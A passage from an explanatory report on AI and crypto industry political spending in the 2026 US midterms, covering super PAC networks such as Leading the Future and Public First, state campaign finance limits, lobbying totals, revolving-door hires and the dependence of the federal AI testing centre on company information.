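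Congress became friendlier to the crypto industry. In June 2025, 18 Democrats joined most Republicans in the Senate to pass the GENIUS Act, which set rules the industry wanted for stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar). Fear of Fairshake was probably part of the reason. But members of both parties had been negotiating over stablecoin rules before Fairshake existed, and the network also spent money helping friendly Democrats. Nobody has separated these influences, which is hard to do because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out.

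The 2026 elections damaged Fairshake's reputation. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, the crypto critic Molly White (2026) counts wins for Fairshake in all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive races, about as many as it would have won by choosing sides at random. Roughly half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. Brown won a Senate seat even though the industry spent $64 million opposing him this time.

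The crypto industry's best results came in primaries, as the research would predict. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that backed winners. But they also spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton in the Democratic primary for Senate in Illinois, and she won both the primary and the seat.

White argues that much of the network's power in Congress came from fear of its dominance, which has now shrunk. That is mostly right, though 2026 was not a clean test. Fairshake's three losses in close general elections all came when it backed Republicans, in a bad year for the party. The threat can also work on legislators who expect to win, because surviving $64 million of attacks is exhausting and expensive. But the industry's most famous victim is returning to the Senate, which shows other members that a targeted politician can win.

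### Why companies spend so little

A very large company could afford far more than this. OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks political money, put the cost of the 2024 federal elections at about $16 billion. That covers the presidency and every seat contested in Congress, and includes candidates, parties and outside groups. For a company worth $1 trillion:

$16 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 1.6%

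A technology company's share price often moves that much in a day. Fairshake's entire 2026 spending is about 0.015% of the same trillion dollars.

The comparison overstates the company's spending power, because market value is not cash. If investors value the company at 30 times its yearly profit, it earns about $33 billion a year. Matching everyone else's spending over a two-year election cycle would then take about a quarter of its profits for those years, and shareholders would object. But the company would not need to match everyone, because most seats are safe for one party. Thirty campaigns on the scale of the one against Brown would cost about $1.9 billion, less than 3% of two years' profits.

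Companies have never spent anything like this. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) tried to explain why in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*. Defence firms gave about $13 million in the 2000 election, and the government signed about $134 billion in defence contracts that year. If such small contributions could buy such large contracts, the firms should have given far more, but business committees generally gave candidates much less than the legal maximum. The paper also reviewed about forty studies of votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect on how members voted, or appeared to move votes away from what the donors wanted.

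They concluded that most political money comes from individuals who give because they care about politics, much as they might give to a charity, and not as an investment. Candidates can raise plenty from such people, so no single company's gift is worth much to them.

The argument is persuasive about ordinary contributions, but it predates super PACs, and a gift of a few thousand dollars is weak evidence about an attack costing tens of millions. It also doesn't account well for threats. If Chamon and Kaplan are right, a company may spend little because the threat of spending more is enough.

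Companies also hold back because they share the benefits of political victories. A carmaker that pays to weaken an emissions rule weakens it for its competitors too. Crypto firms got around this by pooling their money, and by August 2024 they had supplied nearly half of all corporate money in that year's elections, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. A dominant AI company would get most of the benefit of a favourable AI law without pooling money, so it would probably spend a larger share of its wealth than companies have in the past. Voters would still be hard to persuade, though, and politicians might still punish the company for backing the losing side.

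### State attempts to restore limits

Montana's voters limited corporate political spending in 1912, and the Supreme Court struck down the limit a century later on the basis of *Citizens United*. On 3 November 2026, the state's voters approved Initiative 194, which bars corporations from spending to influence any election in the state, by about 65% to 34%. Mabie (2026) reports in *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* that opponents sued that night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it.

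The initiative's supporters have tried to avoid the free-speech question. Corporations exist only because state law creates them, and states decide what powers they have. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose paper partly inspired the measure, argues that no court has ever required a state to give corporations the power to spend on politics. On this view, Montana has stopped granting a power without taking away any right.

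Osmonbekov (2026), in *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*, reported that critics doubt the Supreme Court will accept Montana's theory. Their doubt is well founded, because the majority in *Citizens United* said that a state may not make corporations give up free speech in return for the legal advantages it gives them, and Montana's theory looks very like that bargain in different words. The plaintiffs suing to overturn the initiative include nonprofits and the state Republican Party, which relies partly on corporate money. Winger (2026), in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*, notes that the law exempts news corporations and that the case has gone to Judge William Mercer, a Trump appointee.

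Hawaii passed a similar law first. Governor Josh Green signed Act 11 in May 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027 unless a court stops it. It also covers companies from other states that do business in Hawaii, as any law aimed at a large AI company would have to. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), published by an advocacy group that supports the law, lists two federal lawsuits before the same judge, both awaiting rulings in mid-November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, filed one of them. In *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026), it objects that the law silences nonprofits and trade associations as well as businesses.

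Maine tried to limit donations to super PACs instead. In 2024 its voters set a $5,000 annual limit on gifts, from people as well as companies, to committees that spend independently on state and local candidates. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine ruled the law unconstitutional in July 2025. A federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*) and had apparently not ruled by early December.

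The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who is behind the Maine law, wants the case to reach the Supreme Court. He argues that *SpeechNow* does not follow from *Citizens United*, because a donor to a fully independent super PAC may not be independent of the candidate (Davis, 2026, *How the Supreme Court campaign finance ruling is altering Maine's ongoing legal battle*). A senator could promise a company a favour in return for a gift to a friendly super PAC without the super PAC's staff knowing.

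This is a better argument than Montana's, because it uses the Court's own narrow definition of corruption and because the justices have not yet ruled on the question. But the Court mentioned in passing in its June 2026 opinion that super PACs have a First Amendment right to receive unlimited money, so at least some of the majority have probably made up their minds.

Maine's limit would also restrain the founders and investors of AI companies more than Montana's Initiative 194 would, because the initiative does not cover their personal gifts. A billionaire could still avoid Maine's limit by buying advertisements directly, which *Buckley* has protected since 1976.

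## What AI super PACs spent and won in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 midterms were the first elections in which people from the AI industry spent heavily on congressional races. Super PACs focused on AI put about $79 million into races for 68 House and Senate seats, less than half of what the crypto industry spent, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About $50 million of the AI money helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. Most of it came from two networks that disagree about how the government should regulate AI.

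### Two networks

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC in August 2025. It supports a single set of light national rules that would override state AI laws. Its largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna.

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards, legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and freedom for states to make their own AI laws. Anthropic is its best-known backer. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future probably would not exist if Anthropic had not been supporting state AI laws (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026).

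The two networks' positions overlap. Both accept some regulation, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Brad Carson, who heads Public First's nonprofit, would accept a federal law that overrides state laws if it were comprehensive. In Texas, one of Public First's super PACs spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Republican candidate for the House. She told the Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and hoped to help write Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asks Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, so Mealer sounded closer to Public First's rival on the main question dividing the two networks.

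Published figures for what Leading the Future raised range from about $75 million to more than $140 million. The higher figure is the network's own and includes affiliated groups, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog that wants stricter campaign finance rules, listed $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and another $25 million from each of the firm's two founders. Adding the Brockmans' $25 million brings that total to $125 million. But this almost certainly counts the same $50 million twice, once as the firm's gift and once as the founders', because OpenSecrets had counted only a little over $75 million by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future had also said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, but they gave only half of it.

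Public First said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million, but the nonprofit at the centre of the network does not name its donors, so the source of most of the rest is unknown.

### How the money travelled

Leading the Future gives money to other committees, which buy the advertisements. American Mission supports Republicans, Think Big supports Democrats, and a Florida committee backed the Republican Byron Donalds for governor. This lets the same donors fund advertisements that praise a "MAGA warrior" in one district and support a Democrat in another. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors and has reportedly paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry.

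The two party arms paid nearly all of their money to two companies registered in Delaware on the same day, 30 October 2025. Neither company has a website or, apparently, any clients outside the network. More than $30 million had gone through them by late October 2026, according to an Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission in May, Campaign Legal Center argued that the companies are shells that hide who makes the advertisements and does the consulting, which super PACs must disclose. Leading the Future has called its tactics legal, and the commission has too few members to rule on the complaint.

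This is less serious than hiding donors, since the public knows who funded Leading the Future. But it could make illegal coordination harder to detect. If a consultant worked for both a candidate and the super PAC supporting that candidate, the super PAC's reports would not show it.

Public First discloses less about its funding. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is tied to three super PACs: Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026. Jobs and Democracy PAC received another $3.3 million from Public First PAC, which does name its donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave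 Public First PAC more than $2 million.

Anthropic gave its $20 million on the condition that Public First Action use it to educate the public about AI policy and not to influence elections. The condition is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic's money can pay for policy work that the nonprofit would otherwise have funded from other gifts, freeing those gifts for elections. The nonprofit is also not allowed to make politics its main activity, so the more it spends on other work, the more it can spend on politics. Anthropic may well have wanted to stay out of individual races, but its gift still increased Public First's influence on them.

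### The primaries

Both networks spent most of their money in primaries, where research suggests campaign spending is most likely to work. Texas, which voted in March, had many open seats because several members of Congress were retiring and Republicans had redrawn the districts. American Mission spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Musk's super PAC. The group paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him, according to the Texas Tribune, and he won the Republican nomination. It also spent about $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann, who won hers. Steinmann's television advertisement promised to "promote and advance American innovation" and, like most of the AI networks' advertisements, did not mention AI.

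By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had primaries still to come. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and won 10. These win rates, both above 90%, are a poor measure of power over elections because they ignore how much was spent on each race. CNBC put Public First's spending through the end of June at $20 million, and about $15 million of that had gone to supporting Alex Bores, its only losing candidate.

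White's *Election results* covers 88 seats where crypto and AI super PACs spent money in the primaries. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, but they spent 28% of the money on the losing side. Super PACs can raise their win rate by spending small sums on candidates who would win anyway.

Leading the Future's record is harder to dismiss because the super PAC entered some crowded primaries without an incumbent, where paying for nearly half of a candidate's advertising could decide the race. But nobody can tell from the result alone whether Gober would have won without its help.

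AI super PACs spent smaller sums on state politics, where each dollar may have more influence. A super PAC backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state primaries, including races for the legislature, which plans to take up data centres in 2027.

### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future supported the weaker version of the law that the governor eventually signed, but it attacked Bores because he had pushed for a stricter one. Public First and other groups spent more to help him than Leading the Future spent against him.

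Four counts of the spending give different totals:

| Count | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | Whose money it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sledge | not given | not given | $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
| Stan | about $15 million | more than $8.1 million | about $23 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | Leading the Future and all super PACs favouring AI safety |
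| White | not given | not given | about $27 million | All the AI and crypto super PACs she tracks |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives the lowest total, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the next lowest. Both count the same two networks, so they probably differ in which affiliated committees they include. Rogelberg adds about $4 million from other groups that supported Bores. White puts combined spending on this primary and the Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska at $105.6 million. Subtracting about $64.2 million for Ohio and $14.1 million for Nebraska leaves roughly $27.3 million, which matches Rogelberg's total. The best figure for the AI industry as a whole is therefore $27 million, which means that about a third of all AI super PAC spending in the cycle went into this primary.

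Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but probably did not cause his loss. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. More than twice as much AI money also supported Bores as opposed him. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, which a critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible.

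It also did not get a congressman who agreed with it. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and on election night he told both companies that he would not take direction from either.

### The retreat before November

Brockman had told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give more. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), he wrote in an internal message that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. OpenAI had just published a statement saying that no outside political group spoke for it. Some of its employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them promised more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that wants tougher rules. The Guardrails Alliance said pressure from employees had changed Brockman's mind. This is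 plausible, because his message was about the effect on staff.

The networks then mostly stayed out of the close contests for control of Congress. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had about $34 million in the bank. Public First had spent $1.1 million, almost all of it in the previous few days.

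Outside observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how much the public disliked AI. Leading the Future did not comment. It also had other reasons to hold back. Advertising changes few votes in general elections, and a group that wants allies in both parties gains little by helping either one win a majority. Supporting a candidate for a safe seat costs little, and the winner may vote on AI bills for many years.

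Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. Its one large expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her.

### The November results

On the morning after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, listed the twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by then. AI groups had spent money on nine of them, in the primary or in the general election:

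| Race | AI money | Candidate it favoured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | nearly $4.1 million | Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | just over $1 million | Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000, in the primary | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 | Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 | Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
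| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 | Roger Marshall (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for, in the primary; $612,000 against, in the general election | Laurie Buckhout (Republican), then her opponent | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | about $1.6 million, including $977,000 in the primary | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000, in the primary | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |

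White's figure for South Carolina is lower than Stan's, probably because it leaves out some late spending.

The industry's side lost six of these races and won two, and in North Carolina AI groups worked against each other. Leading the Future's candidate Graham lost, and so did Public First's candidate Marques, whom it had helped through his primary. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own side of the industry had already lost much more money on Bores.

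Public First's clearest win was in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. A super PAC focused on AI regulation and funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen had supported Rutinel in the Democratic primary.

White found that crypto and AI super PACs put $74.7 million behind losers in competitive races and only $28.3 million behind winners. Most of the losing money came from crypto groups, and the Ohio Senate race accounts for $64 million of the losing total. The AI industry did badly in November, but on White's figures AI groups spent only about $7 million on the six losing candidates, less than a tenth of their spending for the whole cycle.

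The super PACs did much better in safe seats, but those wins are much weaker evidence that their spending mattered. According to White, safe contests made up 61% of the races that super PACs from both industries entered but only 18% of the dollars, while competitive contests made up 26% of the races and 72% of the dollars. She counted a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or gave one party only a slight advantage, and she used polling for primaries. None of the major networks backed an underdog, so their win rates mainly reflect how well they identified candidates who would have won anyway.

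### Did voters reject the AI industry?

One explanation for these losses is that voters dislike AI and so rejected the candidates that AI super PACs supported. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and on the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Polls do show that AI is unpopular:

- In an NBC News poll from March 2026, 57% of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits.
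- Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites this poll and says people mainly gave environmental and quality-of-life reasons.
- Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio in the autumn. About three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to vote for a candidate.

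The Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against the industry's super PACs, paid for the Data for Progress poll. Such questions also exaggerate the effect, because they tell people something about a candidate that most voters never learn, and then ask about nothing else. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI rose in importance more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. People who strongly dislike AI can still choose a senator for other reasons.

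A simpler explanation for the November results is that it was a very bad election for Republicans. Democrats won Congress, and *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028* (Hallas, 2026) reported that they were on track for full control of government in at least five closely contested states. In White's nine races, seven of the eight Republicans lost, including two whom AI groups had helped only in their primaries. The one Democrat whom AI groups supported by name won. A national swing toward Democrats would produce that pattern even if no voter had thought about AI. A fair test of the backlash explanation would compare AI-backed Republicans with other Republicans in similar seats.

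The national swing probably explains most of the lost races. Public backlash better explains why, before anyone voted, the AI industry's super PACs used names that did not mention AI and ran advertisements about other subjects, and why OpenAI's president stopped giving. The backlash seems to have limited the industry's political spending more clearly than it changed election results.

In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Charles 2026, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*). This is useful evidence because people with a stake in an industry do not often call its political spending a failure. But Altman had a motive to distance OpenAI from an unpopular super PAC, and he spoke a month before the general election.

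### What the winners may owe

A few embarrassing losses in 2026, the networks' first attempt, can also be read as weak evidence about their influence. Most of the candidates they supported won their primaries, and the next Congress may write the first broad national AI law. Ian Vandewalker, an expert on political money at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Texas Tribune that politicians notice who spends on their behalf. He expects legislators to listen to the industry, and thinks some may be afraid of angering it, since it will probably spend again. The experiment by Kalla and Broockman, in which donors found it much easier to meet senior congressional officials, supports his expectation that legislators will listen.

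Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, was more sceptical in the same article. He pointed out that the super PACs chose candidates who already agreed with them, and that new members have little say over what Congress does. Roberts has the better argument about votes, because if Gober would have favoured light regulation anyway, the $747,000 did not change his view, though it may have helped put him in a position to act on it. The money probably matters most on narrower questions where a new member has no settled view, such as how a bill defines an AI developer's liability.

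Bores's defeat is the industry's best evidence that it can frighten politicians. Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly sending a message to other politicians, with Leading the Future warning that it would attack anyone who pushed for regulation without consulting the industry, and Public First promising to help those who did.

AI super PACs now pose a weaker threat to state legislators considering AI bills than Fairshake did after the 2024 elections. Their $8 million in attacks on Bores brought him $19 million in support and made him nationally known, and he said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Lasher, who won, held similar views. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign, and won his June race for the state Senate.

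Neither network did well on the first test of informal rule, getting one's way against opposition. A dominant AI company might do better with the same money, because much of the industry's spending in 2026 went towards opposing other parts of the industry.

Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, about twice what it spent on the 2026 general election. Unless Brockman gives again or it finds new donors, it will depend almost entirely on Andreessen Horowitz's founders in 2028. The AI industry has many potential donors. In September Campaign Legal Center valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and as AI companies list on the stock market, their employees can sell shares and donate the proceeds. Kovacevich doubts that the two sides will soon have another fight like the one over Bores. They may find it more useful to spend earlier and more quietly, in open primaries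 and state legislative races where a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for half of a candidate's advertising.

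## Lobbying and hiring between AI companies and government

AI companies also try to influence officials who are already in office. They pay lobbyists, hire former officials and send some of their own people into government. The movement of people between government and the companies it affects, known as the revolving door, can give companies influence in three ways. Officials may treat a firm leniently because they hope it will hire them. Officials who come from an industry may sincerely share its outlook and act on it. A government that lacks its own experts has to rely on the companies it oversees for staff and information.

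### Federal lobbying in 2026

Eleven large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 10% more than a year earlier, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a political reform group. Munis (2026) reported the group's first-quarter figures in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*.

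| Company | January–March | April–June | Lobbyists, April–June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $7.1 million | nearly $6 million | 86 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $4.13 million | $5.3 million | 111 |
| Microsoft | not given | about $3 million | not given |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | not given |
| Nvidia | not given | $1.25 million | not given |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million | not given |

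These six companies paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, 31 of whom worked for at least two of them. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose 23% from the second quarter to the third, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a government watchdog. POGO seems to count more spending than Issue One does, so the two groups' dollar totals aren't directly comparable.

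These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's lobbying in the first half of the year cost less than a fifth of its $20 million gift to Public First Action. The disclosures are incomplete, because someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying need not register. Even so, a large lobbying operation costs a company much less than a large election campaign.

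Spending is also a poor measure of influence, because companies lobby hardest when they are in trouble. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In June of that record quarter, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline.

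Many opponents of AI companies also have lobbyists. One in four federal lobbyists now works on AI, according to a Public Citizen count reported by Sludge (2026). The number who mentioned data centres in their filings rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025. The record companies' trade group, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did, according to Bloomberg Government. An association of songwriters and music publishers paid lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

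The AI companies also lobby against each other. Munis reported that in Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill that would shield developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Anthropic backed a different bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents.

### What a lobbyist's connections are worth

Many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measured what those connections are worth by tracking lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24% on average and did not recover. The drop was larger for lobbyists whose senators had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees.

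The lobbyists knew as much about policy after the senator left as before, so clients must have been paying partly for access. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi reached a similar conclusion in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), after finding that when politicians moved to a committee dealing with different issues, the lobbyists connected to them tended to change issues too.

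Neither study measured whether access changed any laws. But the first suggests that purchased connections are a poor basis for lasting rule, because they lose value whenever voters replace a politician. Connections to several Republican senators lost much of their value after the November 2026 midterms. A rich company can hire the winners' former aides instead, but its competitors can do the same.

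### Appointees from the industry

David Sacks is the best-documented case of an investor making AI policy. Trump picked him in December 2024 to be his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2024). Sacks had co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in both industries. Its holdings have included the defence company Anduril and the AI coding company Replit, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

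A federal criminal law bars officials from working on government matters that affect their own finances. The official who appointed them can waive the ban after deciding that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. A White House memo of 5 March 2025, cited in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, gave Sacks such a waiver. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* reported that the waiver covered decisions affecting the digital asset industry as a whole. A month before the memo, Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules.

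A second waiver covered AI. Sacks sold holdings including Amazon, Meta and Musk's AI company, xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). Temporary appointees often receive waivers, but Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, found the breadth of Sacks's waivers highly unusual and called them a sham.

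Clark is right that a waiver this broad leaves little of the rule in force. But it is much harder to show that the investments changed what Sacks did. He and the president both favoured light regulation of AI, so he may well have given the same advice without owning anything. Hundreds of small stakes also give an official more reason to help the whole industry than to help any one firm. In October 2025 Sacks publicly accused Anthropic, one of the industry's leading companies, of scaremongering to capture regulators.

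Sacks was a special government employee, a status that lets people keep private jobs while working for the government for up to 130 days in any 12-month period. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) asked how many days he had worked. He left the post in March 2026, more than a year after he began, according to Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). This does not prove that he broke the limit, which counts only days worked. He remained influential after leaving, becoming co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. In September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

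Trump had appointed the council's first members the day before Sacks announced his exit (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). According to Issue One, they include Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison, and Marc Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's largest donors. The council can only advise. If Issue One is right, the White House did Zuckerberg and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai a more concrete favour by intervening to spare them from testifying to the Senate about child safety.

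Several other technology executives and investors took government jobs in Trump's second term:

- Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz until late 2024, became a senior White House adviser on AI.
- Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term. He then worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, and returned in 2025 to direct the White House science office.
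- Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering in May 2025.

In June 2025 the Army Reserve made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new part-time unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI and was advising Thinking Machines Lab. Three days after the ceremony the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI. Officials usually negotiate such contracts over months, so the timing may be a coincidence, though it looks bad. In July the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling, and none of those companies had an executive in the unit.

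The legal scholar James Kwak calls it cultural capture when regulators come to share an industry's views because they respect its people, identify with them or know them socially. This may be the most important way appointees from AI companies affect policy. It is also the hardest to prove, since a president who wants light regulation will appoint people who already believe in it. Such appointees usually leave with the president who chose them, so a company that relied on them would fail the test of keeping its hold under the next president.

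### Officials and their future employers

AI companies have hired senior officials from both parties:

- Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June.
- Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic in 2025.
- Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, also went to Anthropic.
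- Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, became president of Meta in January 2026.
- Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in that term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026.

Powell McCormick and Liddell had left government years earlier, so they could not have done favours in office in return for these jobs. The companies more likely wanted their experience and standing with Republicans. Kelly's move deserves more attention because her institute tested Anthropic's models. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and there is no public evidence that it favoured either.

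In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found such favouritism at the US patent office. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. This makes it less likely that firms had simply hired the examiners who happened to handle their strongest applications. The patents these examiners granted were cited less often by later patents, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

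*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015), followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private firms that defended companies against the commission had generally been tougher in their cases than their colleagues. Law firms want good litigators, and lawyers can show their skill by winning hard cases. But the study also found some sign of leniency among lawyers in Washington, so the wish to show skill and the wish to please future employers can exist in the same agency.

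The difference probably depends on what employers can see and what they pay for. A litigator wins or loses in public, but hardly anyone outside the applicant's firm notices one generous patent decision. Testing AI models partly resembles both jobs. AI companies want to hire people who are good at finding flaws, which rewards tough testing. But the federal testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), so outsiders are unlikely to notice if it tests a company leniently.

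### What only the companies know

That centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the Commerce Department office that tests AI companies. It succeeded Kelly's institute, is tiny and has no permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, including Kratsios, a former executive of an AI supplier.

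Even a large and independent centre would depend on the companies for information. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but evaluators need a company's cooperation to learn:

- what an unreleased model can do, and whether the company is already using it internally;
- what the model could do without its safeguards, which requires a special version;
- whether the test questions were in its training data, in which case a high score may only show that it memorised them;
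- what the model wrote while working out an answer, which companies often hide from customers;
- how customers actually misuse the model, which the company can see in its usage records.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safety tasks for which only a leading developer can take primary responsibility, including checking training data, watching for illicit use and handing over models for testing before release. An executive order asks but does not require companies to submit models for review 30 days before release.

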